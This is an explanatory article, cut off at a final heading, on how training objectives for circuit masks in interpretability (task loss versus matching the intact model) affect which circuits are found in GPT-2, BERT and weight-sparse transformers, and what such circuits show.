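# Training objectives for circuit masks: matching the model versus solving the task

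## Circuit masks, ablation and the parts of a training objective

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does from the computations inside it. They often look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components or connections that they propose as producing a given behaviour. One tool for finding a circuit is a circuit mask, a set of switches attached to every component or connection. Researchers freeze the trained network and train the switches so that few stay on while the network still produces the behaviour.

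To test whether a behavior survives masking, researchers can compare the masked network's outputs with the correct answers to a task or with the full network's outputs, including its mistakes. They must also choose what to substitute for the outputs of the switched-off parts, because the rest of the network was trained with input from those parts. Both choices affect which circuit they find and what it is evidence for.

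The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Performance is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

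Two other tasks recur alongside IOI. Greater-Than, from Hanna, Liu and Variengien's *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Docstring, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), gives the model a Python function whose documentation describes some of the arguments in order, and the model should continue with the name of the next argument.

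### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. These vectors are called the residual stream, and they initially encode each token and its position. Each of the model's twelve layers has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Every head and MLP takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

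Since components only ever add to the stream, the input to any one of them is a sum of what the earlier ones wrote. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put it this way:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the initial encoding, $y_j$ is the output of component $j$, and $f_i$ is the function that component $i$ computes. Each term in the sum represents a connection from one component to another. The network is therefore a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and these connections as edges. An edge can run directly from an early layer to a late one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

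A mask can apply at different levels of this graph. Switching off a node blocks its output to everything downstream, while switching off an edge blocks it to only one recipient. Masks can also apply to individual weights inside a component. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tried their method, subnetwork probing, with masks over weights, neurons and whole layers. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) mask weights and edges together. Bhaskar and colleagues began with edges alone, found that training had trouble reaching very small circuits, and added a second set of masks on the nodes so that many edges could be removed at once.

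With 32,491 switches, nobody can try every combination of settings, so discovery algorithms use other methods to find circuits. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that includes thirteen of these algorithms. One of the best known is ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, which works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the result by less than a threshold. Because it decides on one edge at a time, it can miss effects that depend on several edges together.

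Mask training adjusts all the switches together by gradient descent, so each switch must be able to take values between 0 and 1. Many methods use the hard concrete distribution from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (2017). The training procedure adds random noise to one trainable number per switch, squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, stretches that range slightly past both ends, and clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The clipping gives switches a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or 1 during training. At the end, the researchers round every switch to 0 or 1, for instance at a threshold of 0.5.

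### The general objective

Most mask-training methods fit one template. For a mask $m$ with switches $m_k$, and prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(t_i,\, M_m(x_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where $M_m(x_i)$ is the masked network's output on prompt $x_i$, $t_i$ is the target for that prompt, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. The second term charges a price $\lambda$ for each part kept. (While the switches are still random, the expected number of open switches stands in for the count.) Anyone who uses this template has to settle the target, the distance, the penalty and the replacement activations, and the last of these is easy to overlook because it is hidden inside $M_m$.

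The main dispute is over the target $t_i$. If $t_i$ is the correct answer, the objective is a task loss, as in Cao and colleagues. If $t_i$ is the output of the intact model, meaning the full network with nothing switched off, the objective is a matching loss, as in Bhaskar and colleagues. Yu and colleagues use a target between these two, the intact model's single most probable answer. As with a matching loss, this target includes the model's mistakes, but it leaves out how confident the model was.

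For $D$, the usual choice with a matching loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ is never negative, and it is zero only when they are equal. In a matching loss, $p$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the masked model's. If $p$ instead puts all its probability on the correct answer, the divergence reduces to $-\log q(\text{correct})$, the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a task. The two objectives can therefore share a formula and differ only in the choice of $p$.

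Researchers also choose how much of the vocabulary to include. Bhaskar and colleagues restrict their Greater-Than scores to the hundred two-digit continuations and use the whole vocabulary for their other language tasks. Yu and colleagues object to taking the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because it penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ has no natural value. When Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to circuit discovery, they ran it with values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 250 and got circuits ranging from large to small. Bhaskar and colleagues instead set a target for the fraction of edges to remove and let training adjust the penalty to reach it. With either method, the researcher partly decides how large the circuit is. A light penalty leaves in parts that do nothing, and a heavy one removes parts that make a small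 but real contribution.

### What a switched-off part supplies

To ablate a part is to replace its activation (the vector it outputs on a given prompt) with something else. During training the replacement comes in gradually. If $y_k$ is the activation of part $k$ and $\tilde{y}_k$ is its replacement, the parts downstream receive $m_k y_k + (1 - m_k)\tilde{y}_k$, which is the real activation at $m_k = 1$ and the replacement at $m_k = 0$. Three replacements are common:

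- Zero ablation supplies a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation supplies the part's average activation over a set of reference prompts.
- Counterfactual ablation supplies the part's activation on a counterfactual prompt, which is like the original but with the task-relevant detail changed.

Papers also call the last of these names such as resample ablation and interchange ablation, and they often call the counterfactual prompt "corrupted". They construct this prompt in different ways. For IOI, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Bhaskar and colleagues ask for a small change that gives the prompt a different correct answer.

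The choice of replacement value partly determines which parts a mask keeps. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list it as one of six choices in an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

### Three claims about a circuit

A researcher might make any of three claims about a circuit found by training. The first is that its parts can do the task, and the second is that they suffice to reproduce the model's behaviour. Neither of these implies the other. If the intact model makes mistakes, a masked model that corrects them does the task without reproducing the behaviour, while one that repeats them does the reverse. The third claim is that the intact model uses these parts in this way when it runs normally, which is what most people in the field want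 to establish.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the intact model's behaviour when everything else is ablated, so it bears on whether the circuit's parts suffice. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, 26 attention heads that they traced largely by hand, has an average logit difference within 0.46 of the intact model's 3.56, so they report that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. That figure compares two averages, so an overshoot on one prompt can cancel an undershoot on another. A KL divergence computed prompt by prompt avoids this because it is never negative. Yu and colleagues use "functional faithfulness" to mean something different, the circuit's accuracy on the task. That accuracy is evidence that the parts can do the task, but only weak evidence about whether they reproduce the model.

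A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts of the model that do the task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them scores perfectly on faithfulness. A further criterion, completeness, therefore requires that nothing outside the circuit can still do the task. Yu and colleagues test this directly by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the model performs at about chance level.

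Wang and colleagues' own definition is more demanding. It requires $F(C \setminus K)$ and $F(M \setminus K)$ to stay close for every subset $K$ of the circuit, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit and $M$ is the whole model. The circuit and the model should therefore respond similarly when the same components are removed. Their circuit did well when they chose the subsets at random or by type of head. But when they searched for the worst case, they found subsets where the two values differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

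Part of the difficulty is that GPT-2 small has backup heads. The circuit includes Name Mover Heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of these at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name took over. The completeness test also counts these backup components, so a circuit can fail it even if it includes everything the intact model relies on.

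Recent work has drawn more attention to the difference between a circuit that suffices for a behaviour and the one the model uses. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue that more than one circuit can preserve a behaviour under ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces part of the problem to redundant pathways. When a model has several routes to the same result, it can do without any one of them, and small differences in the input data can change which one a pruning algorithm keeps.

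Evidence that a model uses a circuit has to come from the intact model. Wang and colleagues had concluded that the model finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, so they wrote prompts in which both names were repeated. With nothing ablated, the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of these prompts, against 0.7% of ordinary ones. Adding extra mentions of only the wrong name did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, so the result is decent evidence for the general algorithm but weaker evidence for the particular 26 heads.

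### A running example

A toy model with three components can show how the objectives differ. Suppose the correct answer to an IOI prompt is "Mary", and let $d$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose also that $d$ is the sum of contributions from components $a$, $b$ and $c$. The counterfactual prompt swaps the names, so its correct answer is "John" and $d$ should be negative.

| | Clean prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
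|---|---|---|
| $a$ | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| $b$ | +1 | +1 |
| $c$ | −1 | +1 |
| $d = a + b + c$ | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Component $a$ favours whichever name is right. Component $b$ favours "Mary" on both prompts. Component $c$ pushes against the right name on both. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that behave like $c$ and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. The toy model gets both prompts right. If the two names are the only options, it gives "Mary" a probability of about 92% on the clean prompt and "John" about 62% on the counterfactual one.

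A mask has three switches here, so there are eight possible circuits. The penalty is 0.01 per kept component, and the loss covers only the clean prompt unless otherwise stated.

Real networks are not additive in this way. Their components add their outputs to the residual stream, but each computes its output from what earlier components added, so switching off $a$ would in general also change $b$ and $c$. A normalisation step just before the logits then rescales the total, so even a component's direct contribution depends on the other components' outputs.

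## Training a mask to give the right answers

The task loss came to circuit research from an older method called probing. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher freezes the model and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors the model computes for it. If the probe does well, the vectors probably contain that information. But the probe has trainable parameters too. A linear probe misses anything the model encodes nonlinearly, and a larger one can learn the task itself, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech.

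Cao and colleagues wanted a probe that adds as little as possible to the model. They looked for a subset of the model's existing weights that performs the task when all the other weights are zero.

### Subnetwork probing step by step

They used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that produces a vector for each token of a sentence. They tried three tasks: tagging parts of speech, dependency parsing (finding the word that each word attaches to grammatically) and recognising named entities such as people and places.

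BERT's weights $\phi_k$ stay frozen. BERT does not output part-of-speech tags, so Cao and colleagues add a classification head and train it together with the mask. For tagging, the head is one linear layer followed by a softmax.

The switches follow the hard concrete distribution. If $\theta_k$ is a switch's trainable number and $U_k$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, the switch's value $Z_k$ is

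$$S_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{U_k}{1-U_k} + \theta_k\Big)\right), \qquad Z_k = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,S_k - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a temperature that sets how close to 0 or 1 the values tend to be. The higher $\theta_k$ is, the more likely the switch is to be on. The masked model runs with the weights $\phi_k Z_k$, so a switch at 0 sets its weight to zero. In most of their experiments, Cao and colleagues give each neuron one switch, which turns all 768 of its incoming weights on or off together.

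The masked model and the head label a sentence, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct labels. The penalty is the expected fraction of switches that are not exactly 0, which has a simple formula. $Z_k$ is above 0 whenever $S_k$ is above 1/12. The log-odds of 1/12 are $\log\frac{1}{11}$, and solving for $U_k$ gives a probability of $\sigma(\theta_k - \beta\log\frac{1}{11})$. With $N$ labelled examples and $K$ switches, the whole objective is

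$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_U\big[-\log q_{\phi Z}(y_i \mid x_i)\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\Big(\theta_k-\beta\log\tfrac{1}{11}\Big)$$

where $q_{\phi Z}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the masked model and head give to the correct label $y_i$. Cao and colleagues keep $\lambda$ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half, and hold it constant after that. The head and mask therefore have time to learn the task before the penalty starts closing switches.

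This objective uses the task labels as its target, not the intact model's output. The labels are the only target available for these tasks, because BERT produces no tags until someone trains a head.

### What the probe was built to find out

The subnetwork probe labelled 93.4% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 90.3% for a probe with one hidden layer on top of the unmasked model. The gap was wider in parsing, where the subnetwork probe scored 86.9% and the other probe 76.7%. Fine-tuning, which retrains all of BERT's weights, reached 95.7% on parts of speech and 89.9% on parsing.

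Cao and colleagues also compared how much each probe adds by counting the bits needed to store its trained parameters. Each switch in a mask takes one bit. With a single switch for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, the mask took 72 bits, and accuracy on tagging and parsing was still high. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy fell steeply at around 20,000 bits. These counts leave out the classification head, which both probes have. Since 72 bits cannot hold much knowledge of English grammar, most of the ability must come from BERT's weights or from the head. To separate those two, they ran the same probes on copies of BERT with randomised weights.

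The masks for tagging kept weights in lower layers than the masks for parsing, and the masks for named entities kept weights in even higher layers. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer.

All of this bears on whether BERT contains a property that somebody could extract with little effort. It doesn't show whether BERT uses that property. BERT was trained mainly to fill in missing words, and it could encode parts of speech without relying on them for that task. The intact model also never runs with the masked weights set to zero, so the subnetwork's computation may not occur in it at all.

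Conmy and colleagues had to change the method when they adapted it to circuit discovery, which aims to explain something the model already does. They removed the head, since a language model produces next-token predictions without one. They replaced the loss on labels with the metric that ACDC used, usually the KL divergence from the intact model. They also replaced the zeros with activations from a counterfactual prompt.

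### What a task loss rewards

A mask can be trained on the task loss without the head. For IOI, the loss on each prompt is $-\log q(\text{Mary})$, where $q$ is the masked model's distribution over next tokens. This loss falls as the probability of "Mary" rises toward 1, even past the probability the intact model gives it. If the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 92%, its loss is 0.08, and a mask that raises the probability to 97% cuts the loss to 0.03.

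The incentive is strongest on prompts that the intact model gets wrong. If the model gives the right answer a probability of only 10%, the loss on that prompt is 2.3, almost thirty times the loss at 92%. Training can therefore lower the loss most by removing parts whose absence corrects the model's mistakes, but a researcher would need those parts to explain the mistakes.

The toy model with components $a$, $b$ and $c$ is small enough to check every mask. Under zero ablation, a component that is switched off contributes nothing to the logit difference $d$. On the clean prompt, the eight masks score as follows:

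| Components kept | $d$ | Probability of "Mary" | Task loss | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| $a$ | 2.5 | 92% | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| $b$ | 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.323 |
| $c$ | −1 | 27% | 1.313 | 1.323 |
| $a, b$ | 3.5 | 97% | 0.030 | **0.050** |
| $a, c$ | 1.5 | 82% | 0.201 | 0.221 |
| $b, c$ | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| $a, b, c$ | 2.5 | 92% | 0.079 | 0.109 |

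The best mask keeps $a$ and $b$, and the masked model gives the right answer a higher probability than the intact model does. The mask drops $c$, although $c$ is active on every prompt and changes the intact model's output.

Changing the penalty does not restore $c$ to the best mask. Even when $\lambda$ is zero, so that keeping a component adds no penalty, the best mask is $\{a, b\}$, because $c$ makes the task loss worse whichever other components are on. With $\lambda$ above about 0.05, the best mask also drops $b$, and above about 0.61 it drops everything.

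The choice of prompts matters for $b$, which favours "Mary" whatever the prompt. Training keeps $b$ here only because "Mary" is always the right answer. If training covers the clean and counterfactual prompts equally, $b$ does more harm than good, and the best mask is $a$ alone, with a total of 0.089, compared with 0.136 for $\{a, b\}$ and 0.306 for the whole model. A balanced dataset can therefore remove a component with a fixed preference, but it does not restore $c$, which opposes the right answer on both prompts.

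The purpose of the heads in GPT-2 small that resemble $c$ may be to hedge. Hedging is useful on ordinary text, where a sentence like the IOI prompt could continue in several ways, but it only adds to the loss on a dataset where the indirect object is always correct.

Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem when they used ACDC to optimise the logit difference on IOI, and the circuits it found did not include those heads. With the KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds. In one run of an early version that maximised the logit difference, the partly pruned model reached 5.0 at one point and 1.5 at another, compared with about 3.55 for the intact model. ACDC does not train a mask, but it has the same problem as mask training when the score simply goes up with the right answer.

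Some evaluations now score the two goals separately. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtracts the logit difference with everything ablated from both the circuit's and the intact model's, then divides the circuit's result by the model's. In the toy model, $\{a, b\}$ has a ratio of 3.5/2.5, or 1.4. The benchmark's circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of this ratio across circuit sizes, so 1.4 counts as better than 1. Its circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so 1.4 counts as an error of 0.4. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the performance ratio for finding circuits that make a model do well on a task, and the distance for explaining the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

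### Masks that outperform the model

Sometimes a researcher wants a mask that performs better than the full model, in order to find an ability that the model shows only weakly. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used subnetwork probing this way to study compositional generalization, the ability to understand a new sentence by combining familiar words and structures in a new way.

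A small transformer was trained from scratch on 80,000 sentences, once to translate English into Japanese and once to convert sentences into logical formulas (semantic parsing). In the training data, a prepositional phrase could modify only a direct object, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The model was then tested on sentences where the phrase modifies an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or a subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

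The model was nearly perfect on new sentences of a familiar kind but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Kumon and Yanaka split the unfamiliar sentences into two parts, trained masks on one part using the correct answers, and tested them on the other. The figures below are the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Phrase modifies | Full model | Subnetwork |
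|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Semantic parsing | indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation | subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Semantic parsing | subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

Switching off part of the network raised accuracy on indirect objects from about 50% to over 90%. The subnetworks still kept roughly 50 to 70% of the weights in each layer.

To find out how the subnetworks did this, Kumon and Yanaka used LEACE, which edits a model's activations so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen piece of information from them. Removing all information about how words group into phrases cut the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero, so they do depend on syntax. Removing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy on the indirect-object sentences by much less, although a model that composes meanings by rule should also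 fail without it. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetworks rely partly on syntax and partly on some non-compositional shortcut.

Kumon and Yanaka also tracked the subnetworks during training. In translation, the subnetwork's accuracy with syntactic information removed had mostly stopped changing by epoch 200, while its overall accuracy kept rising through epoch 500. They take this to mean that the model learned the shortcut early and the compositional part gradually. The full model's accuracy on these sentences improved only slightly over the same period, so the change was hard to see from its outputs.

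The result is good evidence that the trained weights contain most of what the task needs. It is weaker evidence that the model had already learned to solve the task, because Kumon and Yanaka trained the masks on correct answers to the kind of sentence they had kept out of the model's training data. They rely on the finding that a mask can learn little by itself, but the most striking support for that finding came from a 72-bit mask. Their own masks have a separate switch for every weight, which gives them far more capacity to learn. This matters most for translating sentences with modified subjects, where the full model got nothing right and the subnetworks' accuracy varied widely between runs.

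The subnetwork could not explain the full model's behaviour. The full model mistranslates about half of the indirect-object sentences, and a subnetwork that translates over 90% of them correctly lacks whatever causes most of those errors.

### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

The most prominent recent use of a task loss is in work from OpenAI by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they train small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and its role should be easier to understand. To test this, they measure how small a circuit can be and still do a task.

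They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they train a mask over nodes, which are much smaller than heads and MLPs. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The objective is the cross-entropy on the right answer plus a penalty for each node kept. When the mask switches off a node, they replace its activation with its mean over the pretraining data.

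Each of Gao and colleagues' switches is fully on if its trainable number is above zero and fully off otherwise. This step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the number. They therefore use the step when they run the model and substitute the slope of a sigmoid when they compute gradients.

After training, they search for the number of nodes that brings the loss exactly to a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Because this target is the same for every model, circuit size measures how many parts a model needs to do the task that well, regardless of how well the intact model does it.

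Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits before measuring the loss, because the pruned models' confidence was often badly off. They say they are unsure whether this is principled. A circuit that gives the right answer only a slightly higher logit than the alternatives can then reach the target loss, because scaling up the logits widens the gap. As a result, the intact model's confidence does not affect which circuits pass.

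The main result is that, averaged across tasks, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss than those of a dense model that predicts code equally well. Some are small enough to describe completely, such as the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer computes one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that indicates which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

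Gao and colleagues checked the circuits in two ways. Replacing the activation of every node outside a circuit with its mean preserved performance on the task, which they take to show that the circuit is sufficient. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which they take to show that it is necessary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes both claims about the string-closing circuit for a general audience.

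The necessity check is more informative than the sufficiency check. Training had already selected each circuit for low task loss with everything else at its mean, so the sufficiency check largely confirms that the optimisation worked. Training did not require the rest of the network to fail without the circuit. The network's failure without the circuit rules out a complete second mechanism elsewhere that could take over. It does not establish that each node does the same job in the intact model as in the pruned one, since removing a node that the model needs for some other reason would also hurt performance.

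Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that includes replacing the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs. In early experiments, they found even this part much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that the gap is tolerable because pushing a network into unusual states should harm its performance far more often than it helps. This is reasonable to expect of ablations chosen at random, but mask training searches for the set of ablations with the lowest task loss, so it will tend to find the unusual states that improve performance.

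Their strongest evidence comes from running the intact model on new inputs. In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit they found estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If the intact model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close the list with too few brackets. The intact model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite error, closing a flat list with two brackets.

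That success came from manual work as well as the training objective. Gao and colleagues finished the bracket circuit by hand, removing redundant nodes and rescaling others to compensate. They analyzed circuits this closely for three of the 20 tasks, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time.

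## Do masks trained for the right answers show what the model does?

A mask trained on correct answers may do a task well because the network already did the task, or because the search found parts that happen to produce the right answers once everything else is removed. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers have tried to do so by running the same kind of search where there should be nothing to find, such as in a network with random weights or on a task that no model would have learned. They have also compared the resulting circuits with the intact model and with each other.

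### Masks over random weights

The oldest of these tests comes from image classification. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) studied the "lottery ticket" effect, in which a large network contains small subnetworks that train well by themselves if their weights start from the original random values. To find such a subnetwork, researchers train the full network, delete the weights that end up smallest, and reset the rest to their values before training. They normally then retrain what is left, but Zhou and colleagues measured how well the masked network did without retraining.

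On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the masked random network was nearly 40% accurate. Chance is 10%, which is about what the random network scored with no mask or with a random one. Keeping only weights that were large after training and still had their original sign raised accuracy to 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When Zhou and colleagues also replaced every kept weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy reached 86% and 41%.

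These masks came from a fixed rule applied to a trained copy of the network, not from training the masks themselves, so the masked network's ability to recognize digits came entirely from the choice of which weights to delete. Zhou and colleagues explain this by proposing that masking is itself a crude form of training, because the rule mostly zeroes weights that were already moving toward zero during training. To test this, they froze the deleted weights at their initial values instead of at zero, and the networks then usually trained less well. When they zeroed only the deleted weights that had moved toward zero and left the others at their initial values, the networks did as well as they had under the original method, or better.

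They also optimised masks directly over frozen random weights, which is the same procedure as training a mask with a task loss. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any ability it shows must come from the mask.

Interpretability researchers have argued over how much this should worry them. In one exchange about circuit pruning, a sceptic said that if you search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, you will eventually find one that works as a screw, but you can still learn what real screws are for by examining them. The sceptic also took the random-network results to be another case of the lottery ticket effect, but accepted the correction that lottery tickets still have to be trained, whereas these masked networks work immediately.

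The correction makes the random-network results more surprising, but it doesn't refute the point about screws. A working mask over random weights shows that finding a working mask is weak evidence by itself, though it doesn't show that masks over trained weights are meaningless. A researcher also needs to know how much better the search does on the trained network than on a random one.

### BERT with its training erased

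Cao and colleagues made this comparison for subnetwork probing. They ran their probe on ordinary BERT, on a copy whose encoder (everything above the word embeddings) had random weights, and on a copy where both the encoder and the embeddings were random. The table shows the results next to those of the standard probe with one hidden layer. Scores are percentages on each task's usual measure.

| Task | Probe | Pre-trained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
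|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | hidden layer | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | hidden layer | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | hidden layer | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

Cao and colleagues read these results as favourable to their method. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on a random one. They report that their probe beats the hidden-layer probe on trained BERT in all three tasks and scores much lower than it on the random models for parsing and named entities, which suggests that their probe is less able to learn a task by itself.

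The first half of that argument is well supported, but the second depends mostly on one result. When only the encoder is reset, the two probes score within about a point of each other on every task. When everything is reset, the subnetwork probe scores three points lower on parsing and slightly higher on parts of speech. The difference is large only on named entities, at 30.83 against 53.25.

Comparing scores within each row is more useful for judging what a mask reveals. On parts of speech, resetting the encoder lowers the subnetwork probe's score by less than six points, so a score of 93% is little evidence of what the encoder learned. On parsing, the score drops by over 32 points. A mask over random weights evidently can't recover much sentence structure, and most of the difference must come from something BERT learned in training.

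The random encoder does so well on parts of speech for two reasons. Cao and colleagues point out that it keeps BERT's trained word embeddings and that many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a classifier can do well without using context. The probe also trains a classification head along with the mask. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, so the head can learn which tags go with which words. This probably accounts for much of the 71.53% that remains when the embeddings are random too.

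A circuit for IOI has no such head, so the masked model must produce its answer through GPT-2's own output matrix. This leaves the search less room to learn the task. In that respect, the BERT results may overstate the problem for circuit discovery.

The location of the masks also depended on whether the encoder had been trained. Cao and colleagues increased the penalty as far as they could while keeping accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the remaining weights in each layer. In trained BERT, these weights were concentrated in different layers for different tasks, whereas in the copy with a random encoder they were spread evenly across all the layers. So the mask's location does carry information about the trained model, although this result only distinguishes layers, which is much coarser than a list of edges.

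### Replicating the weight-sparse circuits

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program ran a similar check on Gao and colleagues' pruning method, training new weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and pruning them for three tasks. In the first, the model completes a phrase such as "when Rita ran," with "he" or "she". The second is a simplified version of IOI, and the third asks whether a sentence should end with a full stop or a question mark. The researcher followed the original procedure closely but set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their means, because this usually gave smaller circuits.

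Most of the original findings held up. At a given loss, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though the advantage was weaker on the question-mark task. The circuits also looked interpretable. The researcher then checked whether the circuits described the models they came from.

#### A task the model never learned

One check replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A model wouldn't learn this rule from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means the right word got a probability of about 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

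The researcher found the difference in size somewhat reassuring, and it does suggest that circuit size is informative. If pruning could build any behaviour equally easily, the two circuits should be about the same size. But a 30-node circuit is still very small, and someone who saw only that circuit and its low loss would have no reason to doubt it.

The nonsense circuit works because the model already represents whether a name is male or female, which it needs for choosing pronouns. The mask only has to connect this information to the wrong words. A circuit found with a task loss can therefore correctly show what information the model holds but misrepresent how the model uses it.

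#### The same nodes doing different work

The researcher also compared the activations of individual nodes in the pruned and intact models. One circuit for pronouns depended on a single attention head. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token to set how much attention each one gets, then sums their value vectors, weighted by that attention. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, as expected.

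The pruned circuit contained no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes that the mask kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Averaging over the whole phrase therefore gave nearly the same result as attending only to the name. The circuit correctly shows that the head carries gender information to the last token, but it doesn't show how the intact model finds the name.

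In other cases, pruning changed a node's role. One node in an IOI circuit responded negatively to female names after pruning, but in the intact model it responded positively to male ones. In the pruned model, another was positive at the last token only when the first name was female, and it suppressed "him". In the intact model, its activation at that token didn't depend on the first name. A third distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the intact one.

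These comparisons are more direct evidence than the nonsense task because they concern circuits for tasks the models can do. They also show a limit of testing a circuit by ablation. Removing any of these nodes from the intact model might well hurt its performance, which would seem to confirm the circuit even though the node had a different role.

#### A hundred circuits for one task

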